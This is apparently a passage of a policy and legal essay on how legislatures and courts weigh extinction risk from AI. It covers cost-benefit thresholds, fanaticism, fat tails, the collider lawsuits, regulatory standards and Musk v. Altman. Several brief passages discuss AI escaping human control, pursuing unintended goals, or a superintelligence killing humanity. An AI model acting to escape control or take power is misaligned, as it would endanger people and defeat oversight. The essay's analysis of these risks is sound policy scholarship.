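L can be priced using the value of a statistical life, which American agencies derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million as the current figure. For about 340 million Americans, L is then $4.8 quadrillion, not counting people abroad or people not yet born.

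Suppose a law costs $1 billion a year. The table shows how high the risk must be for the law to pass.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Annual risk needed (p) | Same risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 48,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 4,800 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 480 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 1 in 48 (2.1%) | 19% |

Spreading each forecast from the previous section evenly over the years to 2100 allows a comparison with these thresholds. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent comes to about 0.05 per cent a decade, which is enough to justify the law if it removes 1 per cent of the risk. The AI experts' median of 3 per cent comes to about 0.4 per cent a decade, which is enough if the law removes 0.1 per cent of the risk. The sceptical group's 0.12 per cent falls slightly short of the threshold even in the top row.

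### Whether the law would work

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years is among the most alarming, but if he meant 11 or 12 per cent, the law in the bottom row would still fail. So a superforecaster could vote for a billion-dollar law that Hubinger would vote against, without contradicting herself, if she thought the law much more effective than he did. People argue mostly about p when they discuss these laws, although r matters exactly as much.

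The evidence about r is at least as poor, because nobody has measured how far any law reduces the risk of extinction from AI. California's SB 53 might reduce it if a developer reported an incident, an official understood what the report meant, and someone then stopped a dangerous project in time. Whether each of these steps would happen is a guess. The value of a statistical life hardly matters by comparison, since halving it would only double the thresholds, while the values of r in the table differ a thousandfold.

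A lawmaker who is unsure about r can average over the possibilities. If she thinks a law has a one in ten chance of removing 1 per cent of the risk and will otherwise do nothing, r is 0.1 per cent. But laws can backfire, for instance by driving AI development to a country that takes less care. If she adds a one in ten chance that the law will increase the risk by 1 per cent, r falls to zero, and the law fails however many lives are at stake. This is a serious weakness in arguments that rely only on the size of the catastrophe.

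The formula can also favour drastic measures. If a ban on superintelligence cost Americans $1 trillion a year in lost benefits and halved the risk, the formula would justify it at any annual risk above about 1 in 2,400, or 0.4 per cent a decade, which is almost exactly the AI experts' median. Supporters of a ban would still have to explain how it could halve the risk if other countries kept developing superintelligence.

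### Prevention for the sake of the living

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that such reasoning does not depend on counting trillions of future people, though many people suspect it does. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Assuming these are independent, Shulman and Thornley combine them into a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe in the century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. That gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

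Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they think, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. For a population of 330 million, this would save an expected 181,500 American lives. They value each life at $7 million, a low figure, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Because governments usually count future benefits for less than present ones, they assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7 per cent a year. This leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if future generations are given no weight. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

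They avoid appealing to the far future for political as well as philosophical reasons. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government ought to accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. It might build underground colonies to repopulate the Earth, or pay scientists to give up risky research, and cut Social Security to cover the cost. Voters would not accept such policies. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't imply that governments should go this far, because it starts from what citizens are themselves willing to pay.

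The calculation depends on the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar. But on their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if its effect were half their estimate.

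Shulman and Thornley's argument is also mostly about pandemics. They allow at most $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs. They show separately that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks like COVID-19, so the case for those measures, unlike the case for the AI spending, doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Still, at the cautious values, $10 billion of research would pay for itself if it removed only about 0.15 per cent of the decade's risk from AI. This is a decent case for the research, but it has little bearing on licensing or bans, which aren't in their package.

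Cost-benefit analysis may also be a poor tool for losses on this scale. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, and $4.8 quadrillion is over a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. According to an American Economic Association summary of work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, willingness to pay for protection against one disaster also depends on how much other risk people already bear, so a plan to protect the power grid could change what defence against asteroids is worth. Adding up separate calculations for AI, pandemics and nuclear war could therefore give the wrong total.

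### How much the future adds

Thorstad accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but disputes their arithmetic. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, h. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − h)/h. If h is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. If h is 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand.

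Now suppose a law removes a share r of this century's risk and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by r × h. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − h)/h for the later ones, which add up to v/h. Multiply the two and h cancels, leaving

value of the law = r × v.

Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century. In this model, the level of risk makes no difference to the value of prevention, although people who think the danger is very high usually assume that it makes prevention more valuable.

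They can escape this conclusion by supposing that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent ever after, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value drops to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, to 0.1. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the period will be short. Wisdom may not grow fast enough, and colonies on Mars would be little protection against a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by helping humanity manage other risks. This is a large omission in a debate about AI, since many people who fear AI also expect a safe version to do this.

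Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the reduction would have to apply to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, and no law passed today could achieve that.

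Thorstad also accuses longtermists of ignoring other ways humanity could go extinct. One model in a well-known 2017 estimate put the cost of reducing biological risk at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Once Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century from all causes, and assumes that the spending helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best work on global health. Finally, future populations may be small. If women have about 1.66 children on average, as some demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

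*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad in an online forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. This is a fair reply to anyone certain that the risk will stay at 20 per cent, because the average length of several possible futures can be large even if most of them are short.

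Thorstad's arguments do not affect the calculation for people alive now. He admits that they do little against measures so cost-effective that the benefits to living people would be enough to justify them. He gives lawmakers a good reason not to multiply by 10¹⁶ future lives, but they can still use the formula with the 340 million people now living in the United States.

### Tiny chances and fanaticism

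If lawmakers do multiply by such numbers, they face a problem that Bostrom himself described in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed thief asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the thief claims magical powers and raises his offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the thief is honest, the thief can promise a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is then a thousand days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

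"Fanaticism" is philosophers' term for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain outweighs any moderate gain that is certain. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes to avoid it by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He thinks each person can choose a threshold, and puts his own at about one in two quadrillion. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Any threshold faces the difficulty that a probability depends on the period it covers. An annual risk of 1 in 48,000 is below Buffon's threshold, but over a century it becomes about 1 in 480, far above it.

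In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to find a satisfactory alternative. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. It seems foolish to refuse. He then keeps making the same kind of offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting an unimaginably long life.

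Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless and recommend the final ticket. It may be timid and at some point require turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), thinks recklessness is the least bad of the three. He argues that those who reject fanaticism have to let minute differences in probability count for far too much, or let their choices depend on events in distant parts of the universe that they cannot affect.

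Price thinks that worries like these don't apply to AI, because people who fear it put the probability of disaster in percentages. But a lawmaker should care about the probability that her law will prevent the disaster, which can still be tiny. That probability is p × r, where p is the probability of the disaster and r is the share of it that the law removes. If extinction has a 10 per cent chance and the law removes 0.001 per cent of it, the chance that the law prevents extinction is one in a million. In the worked example, a law costing $1 billion passes the cost-benefit test if it reduces the annual risk of extinction by 1 in 4.8 million.

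Ordinary safety rules rely on odds just as small. A car-safety rule that reduced every American's annual risk of death by 1 in 4.8 million would save an expected 70 lives a year, and few people would call it fanatical. However, the car rule would almost certainly save about 70 people every year, while the AI law would almost certainly save nobody but would have a very small chance of saving everyone. Cost-benefit analysis treats the two as equal. A voter who prefers the car rule isn't irrational, but she would need to explain why 340 million deaths at once should count for less than the same number spread over millions of years.

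The more important protection against fanaticism is a limit on the loss, L. Pascal's mugger wins because he can always promise more. If the law counts only living people, the loss can't exceed the number of people alive, and a measure with a small enough effect will fail however frightening the scenario it addresses. Lawmakers who add 10¹⁶ future lives to the calculation lose most of that protection and then have to choose between Monton's position and Wilkinson's.

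### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a related problem about climate change in a 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The expected loss depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of $10 billion 1 in 1,000, and a loss of $100 billion 1 in 100,000. The expected losses are $100 million, $10 million and $1 million, so the worst cases add little to the total. But if the probabilities are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, each step adds another $100 million, and if the series goes on forever, the total is infinite. A distribution in which extreme outcomes stay this likely has a "fat tail".

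Weitzman's own infinity comes from combining a fat tail with an assumption about human welfare. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Weitzman argued that our uncertainty about warming has a fat tail, because we have too little data to know how fast the probability falls as the warming becomes more extreme. Together, these imply that society should be willing to give up almost everything it has today to secure a little consumption in the worst future. He called this the dismal theorem. He didn't recommend doing so, and noted that the answer becomes finite if there is a limit to how bad the worst outcome can be. But the result then depends largely on that limit, about which we know very little. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers that might have this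 structure.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. He thought the second condition implausible because it implies that people would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of losing everything, which they don't. He added that governments can learn as the climate changes and correct their policies before the worst happens.

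Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss can't guide policy. His point about learning is weaker for AI, at least if the catastrophe is the abrupt kind that Kasirzadeh calls decisive, because there may be no gradual change to observe as there is with global warming. Even if the possible loss is finite, the worst outcome can account for most of the expected loss. In the forecasts described earlier, the median expert's 62 per cent chance of a smaller AI disaster by the end of 2050 amounts to 31 expected deaths if the disaster kills 50 people. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Almost all of the expected deaths therefore come from the outcome for which forecasters have the weakest evidence.

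## What courts treat as too speculative

Legislators can pass a law in response to a forecast, but a judge can act only once someone brings a lawsuit. That person must show that the danger threatens them, that the defendant is breaching a legal duty, and that the evidence is admissible. A claim about extinction can fail on any of these points before anyone considers whether it is true, so a judge who calls a danger too speculative may have said very little about how likely it is.

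### An injury about to happen

In American federal courts, the first obstacle is standing, which requires a plaintiff to show an actual or sufficiently imminent injury that the court can remedy. The Supreme Court stated a strict version of this requirement in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls to clients and sources abroad. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that a reasonable likelihood of interception was not enough. The majority counted five things that would have to happen for the plaintiffs to be injured, and refused to speculate about what independent officials and judges would decide.

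The Court conceded in a footnote in *Clapper* that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and the following year it unanimously treated this as an alternative test. It has never said how large a risk has to be to count as substantial. Just over three months after *Clapper*, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed far more surveillance than the public had known about. The plaintiffs had lost because they could not prove enough of it.

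A low probability of harm does not always defeat a plaintiff. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a challenge to a rule that allowed continued use of an ozone-depleting pesticide. The rule gave each person a lifetime chance of about 1 in 200,000 of developing a non-fatal skin cancer. The environmental group that sued had nearly half a million members, two to four of whom could be expected to develop the cancer, and the court accepted that the group had standing to sue. Three years later, in a case about logging rules, the Supreme Court cast doubt on this kind of statistical reasoning. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, by the legal scholar Bradford Mank (2011), examined what that decision meant for the pesticide ruling. Mank had argued earlier that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

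A plaintiff who feared extinction from AI would have more trouble with the evidence for the estimated risk than with its size. All the estimates discussed earlier are far above 1 in 200,000, but they depend on forecasters' judgement, whereas scientists could trace how the pesticide thinned the ozone layer and how the extra sunlight caused cancer. The extinction estimates also depend on what companies and governments will choose to do, and the Court refused to guess at choices of that sort in *Clapper*.

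### The lawsuits against the collider

The closest precedents for a lawsuit over the risk of human extinction from AI concern the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border where physicists collide particles. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had no lawyer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They feared the collisions might produce a strangelet, a microscopic black hole or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole), and that any of these could destroy the Earth.

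The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" in advance. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the collider wasn't a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 per cent, and had no vote on the council of CERN, the European laboratory that runs the machine. Gillmor also rejected an argument based on Europe's precautionary principle, which was not part of American law.

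Judge Gillmor did not decide whether the collider was safe, whether the plaintiffs had standing, or whether they had sued too late. She wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case* that even if the plaintiffs had won, the Act would only have required a pause while officials wrote an environmental impact statement.

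Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010, on different grounds. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) is a three-page memorandum that sets no precedent. The judges held that he lacked standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and the law required a credible threat of harm. They gave no scientific reason for calling his fear speculative. They added that even if he had shown a real injury, no order the court could make would have stopped the machine, because the American government did not control CERN and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

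According to Ashley Tan, an editor at a technology law journal, the government made a stranger argument in Hawaii, that Sancho's injury was not personal to him because the collider could hurt him only by destroying the entire world. Neither court adopted this argument, and they were right not to. The Supreme Court warned in 1973 that if people could not sue over injuries they shared with many others, nobody could challenge the most widespread harms.

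Courts in Europe also avoided ruling on the physics. Johnson reports that a Swiss court dismissed a lawsuit because a treaty gave CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights denied a request for an urgent order in a short email that gave no reasons.

Much of what defeated these plaintiffs would not protect an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, no treaty makes them immune, and a court order could stop them. But anyone who sued them over the risk of extinction would still have to show a sufficiently imminent injury and identify a legal duty the company was breaching. The environmental act would not supply that duty, because it binds only federal agencies.

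### The German test for a warning

German judges came closer to addressing the substance. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to use its CERN membership to limit the collider's energy to what older machines had reached. She said that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. She relied on the constitutional right to life, which German courts interpret as requiring the state to protect people.

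The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010. Its decision, BVerfG (2010), nevertheless contains principles that favour people who worry about extinction. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. A scientific project may go ahead only if an apocalyptic outcome is practically impossible according to current science and technology. If scientists are discussing an intelligible way such a disaster could happen, or experts cannot fully exclude one, the state has to take suitable precautions. If the state is helping to create the danger, it has to stop doing so.

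Her complaint failed because the court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The judges expected a warning to address the evidence against it, agree with the established knowledge of the field, and describe a mechanism that other people could check. She had offered ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she said nobody had published or worked out even in outline, and had otherwise demanded that the government prove her wrong. The judges reasoned that if the size of the feared disaster excused this, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a catastrophe to suit it.

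The court held that weighing rival scientific views is the government's job and that judges only check whether the government has done it responsibly, so it did not settle the scientific question itself. It also left open whether Germany has to protect people from dangers created by an international organisation. A higher administrative court in Münster later went further. Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules* quotes the judges as finding no evidence to doubt the collider's safety reports.

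A warning about AI should do better under the German test. The few physicists who thought a collider disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, and most of their colleagues thought the models had been refuted. AI researchers have not agreed to dismiss the risk in this way, and their median estimate of the risk in the December 2024 survey was 10 per cent. Critics can also check parts of the argument, such as whether existing systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

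To win, even a complainant with a coherent warning would have to show that the state had taken no precautions, or that its precautions were obviously and completely inadequate. Germany could reply that the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on providers of the most advanced models. Those duties may well be too weak, but a court that leaves the scientific assessment to the government would probably not rule that they are.

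### Stopping a risky project

Suppose a court did have to decide whether to stop a project that might end the world. In a 1986 case Judge Richard Posner, who later wrote the book on catastrophe, proposed a formula for preliminary injunctions, the temporary orders that courts make before a trial. The judge should grant one if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂,

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H₁ is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

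Johnson says that cost-benefit formulas of this kind "blow up" when applied to extinction. If all American lives are worth $4.8 quadrillion, as calculated earlier, and a delay would cost the defendant $1 billion, then under such a formula the judge should order the project stopped whenever the plaintiff has more than one chance in 4.8 million of winning. Some very weak lawsuits would meet that threshold. The Supreme Court largely ruled out this approach in November 2008, when it held in a case about naval sonar and whales that a plaintiff seeking such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible.

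American courts seldom forbid an activity just because it is risky. Johnson finds two exceptions, restraining orders against domestic violence and orders to protect trade secrets. So judges have this power, but using it against an AI laboratory would be very unusual.

She would also have trouble finding neutral experts. In the collider dispute, Johnson writes, every potential witness either wanted to keep a career in science or was afraid of falling into a black hole. John Ellis, a physicist at CERN, told an audience at the lab that the way to end the argument was to get the collider working. Johnson objects that this would have proved nothing, because in some scenarios a microscopic black hole grows inside the Earth for a long time before anyone notices.

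He therefore wants judges to examine the people and the work behind a safety claim. They would look for weak theory and careless science, and ask whether the scientists had been credulous or had reason to favour a particular answer. Arvidsson's doctoral thesis, *Safeguarding the Far Future* (2023), develops this into a procedure that a court or an international agency could use. The procedure would not require anyone to estimate a probability or choose between rival theories, and an unreliable safety assessment would not automatically lead to a ban.

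This approach would fit AI companies quite well, since they test their own models and earn money by releasing them. A judge who cannot tell whether a model might escape human control can still find out whether the testers had enough time and whether managers overruled them. But a careless safety assessment does not show that there is any danger. How careful an assessment has to be depends on how bad and how likely the disaster is, so the judge still has to consider probability when choosing a remedy. Arvidsson also deliberately leaves aside jurisdiction, which ended several of the collider cases.

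### Lead and benzene

Regulatory agencies can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. When a company challenges an agency's action, a court decides whether the legislature gave the agency enough power to take it. Two American cases from the 1970s and 1980s show how much courts' answers can vary.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a maker of lead additives challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's rule on lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and Ethyl argued that this required proof of actual harm. The appeals court disagreed by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity", so either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a smaller one could endanger the public. The agency could rely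 on "theoretical projections from imperfect data", though not on hunches or wild guesses. Congress endorsed this approach the following year by changing the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people.

In 1980 the Supreme Court was stricter with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency assumed that no level was safe. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said that the agency first had to show that workers probably faced a "significant" risk at the existing level. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing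 petrol vapour significant.

By that standard, the risk of extinction from AI is significant on almost any published estimate. Even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 830. But an agency would need substantial evidence for its figure, though Stevens did not demand precision and allowed cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Many reputable scientists think AI could cause extinction, but it is doubtful whether a survey of their opinions would satisfy a court that had rejected the benzene rule.

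The two decisions interpreted different statutes, so neither determines how a court would read a law on AI. Legislators can influence that reading through their wording. If they tell an agency to regulate models that may "endanger" the public, they invite a court to consider severity and probability together, as in *Ethyl*. California's SB 53 uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", which is closer to the benzene test. Wording has mattered more in federal law since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

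### The duty to imagine the worst

For eight years, American law went further and required officials to consider worst cases. Under a rule the White House's Council on Environmental Quality adopted in 1978, if an agency had to make a decision without important information because nobody knew how to get it or it cost too much, the agency had to describe the worst that could happen and say how probable it was. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo of oil in Galveston Bay before approving a port there.

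Agencies complained that opponents could always think of something worse. In 1986 the Council replaced the rule with a narrower one, which still required agencies to discuss unlikely catastrophes, but only if the analysis had credible scientific evidence behind it and was not "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the environmental act itself did not require worst-case analysis.

Officials have still studied some possible disasters. ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) summarises a challenge to a planned laboratory for dangerous pathogens in California. The Department of Energy had studied a terrorist attack on the building and the theft of a pathogen by an insider, and the appeals court found its work adequate. Like extinction from AI, both events depended on human decisions that nobody could predict from past frequencies.

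In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its environmental review rules, including the one on unlikely catastrophes, so there is no longer a government-wide rule on how to treat them. The National Environmental Policy Act still requires agencies to examine "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects, but each agency now follows its own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far their reviews should go. Environmental review was never a promising way to regulate AI models, but the Council's 1978 rule treated missing information as a reason to consider the worst case rather than omit it.

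### Expert evidence and *Musk v. Altman*

Since 1993, federal judges in the United States have had to check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. They may consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it gives wrong answers. Under a 2023 amendment to the federal rule on expert testimony, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. A judge can also exclude evidence because it is irrelevant, or because the risk that it will unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

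An estimate of the probability of human extinction looks very vulnerable to exclusion under these rules, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. Nobody can test it in advance or state its error rate. Testimony about how AI systems behave, and how people might lose control of them, has a better chance of being admitted because an expert can support it with experiments.

The rules came up in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who helped found the company, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. His lawyers called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading authority on AI. Local News Matters reports that at a hearing before the trial, OpenAI accepted Russell's credentials but said his opinions were only personal views. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably let him testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least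 exclude his view that AI as capable as people could threaten humanity's existence.

The lawyer said that Russell put this risk at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. If the annual risk stays constant, the ten-year total is between about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). OpenAI objected that Russell's figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors afraid for their families. Musk's lawyers did not defend a particular number, and cited estimates by industry leaders only to show that there was some risk. The judge said she would reconsider the point before ruling.

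At the trial, the judge limited discussion of AI's risks. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). When Musk's lawyer said that everyone could die because of AI, she replied that it was ironic that his client was building a company in the same field. She added that some people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands, "but we're not going to get into that business", as TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* reports. Russell still testified about dangers ranging from discrimination to psychosis in chatbot users, and warned that the race to build human-level AI was itself a threat to humanity.

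The judge's reported reasons were about relevance. OpenAI had argued that Russell's estimate was unreliable, but in these exchanges she did not rule that it was unscientific. Relevance was a sensible ground because the dispute was about what OpenAI's founders had promised one another. Their fear of AI might help explain why they set up a charity in 2015, whether or not that fear was justified.

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May. Because the claims failed for lateness, neither people who fear AI nor sceptics can cite the case as a ruling on whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

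### When a company challenges a statute

A legislature can consider a risk without a plaintiff or admissible expert testimony. The German parliament's research service had already prepared *LHC Projekt*, a paper for members on the Large Hadron Collider, while the collider's opponents were looking for a court that would hear them. Legislators can also do things that would be improper for a judge, such as funding more research or passing a law that expires after five years.

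American courts accept this difference. When a company argues that an ordinary economic regulation is irrational, the government usually doesn't have to prove anything. In a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore require AI companies to take precautions against a danger that no plaintiff could prove in court. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the collider cases as a reason for legislators to ignore extinction, especially since Judge Gillmor left that dispute to the political process.

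The government has a heavier burden when a law restricts speech, because it must show that the harms it wants to prevent are "real, not merely conjectural", as the Supreme Court put it in 1994. The Court is usually more lenient when a law only requires a business to disclose facts, but in 2018 it struck down a notice that California required of some pregnancy centres, partly because the state had not shown that the harm was more than "purely hypothetical". An AI company that has to publish a safety plan might likewise argue that the harm is hypothetical. California could answer that SB 53 also covers cyberattacks and other disasters far short of extinction, for which the evidence is much better, but a state that relied on extinction alone would have a harder case to make.

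## Acting now or waiting for warning signs

A legislature may have the power to act on a danger that no court would consider, but it still has to decide when to act. Some people who accept that AI could one day threaten humanity think it is too early to pass laws about that threat, because they expect better evidence to arrive in time for legislatures to act.

### The case against regulating yet

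John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, was an early defender of this view in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted scientists to abandon research that could lead to machines beyond human control. McGinnis thought this was hopeless. If the United States stopped alone, he argued, hostile states would have more reason to continue. A treaty would not help, because nobody could verify compliance. International bodies already struggle to police nuclear weapons, which take substantial infrastructure to build, while AI research "can be done in a garage".

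McGinnis also thought the danger was exaggerated. Animals put their own welfare first because evolution favoured those that did, and he saw no reason why a machine with a different history would want power. It might be indifferent to people, but he thought programmers could fix that by making it weigh human values. He wanted the government to fund research on "friendly AI" instead of regulating, with panels of scientists choosing the projects as they do in medicine. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), he argued that the risks are neither imminent nor probable and that regulators could not tell which lines of research create them. He thought subsidies would meanwhile build up knowledge of the dangers.

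McGinnis's claim that dangerous AI could be built in a garage has aged worse than the rest of the argument. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes New York's new law, which has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53. A regulator can find companies large enough to meet them. McGinnis may still be proved right, because Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold like these can stop matching the capability it was meant to capture. If small groups will eventually be able to build dangerous systems, that is a reason to regulate while only a few large companies can.

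His confidence about indifference also looks premature. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024) that no one yet knows how to train a capable system to pursue the goals its makers want, or how to check which goals it has.

The point about rivals is harder to dismiss, but it counts mainly against bans. A duty to report accidents would hardly let a hostile state overtake the United States. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and calls it a fatal mistake to think a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight to win the race. He accepts that AI creates real national security problems, but thinks they call for stronger regulation.

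Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he is concerned about where AI is taking humanity. He still opposes most attempts to control it, because we could "lock ourselves in" to a bad arrangement and so produce the outcome everyone wants to avoid. This is a serious objection to a permanent licensing system, but a much weaker one to a law that expires after a few years.

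### Chances to intervene

Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in Noema that humanity would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could kill everyone. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. Until machines can run the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories by themselves, a superintelligence would need us much as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. Robotics is advancing far more slowly than software, so they expect full automation to take a long time. A superintelligence that controlled weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people sooner, but governments would first have to build weapons it could operate by itself, and the public could try to prevent that. They conclude that we would "know in advance" that the danger was becoming credible. In the meantime they support some research on extinction, but governments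 can pass only so many laws each year, and Richards and his co-authors want those laws to deal with other problems.

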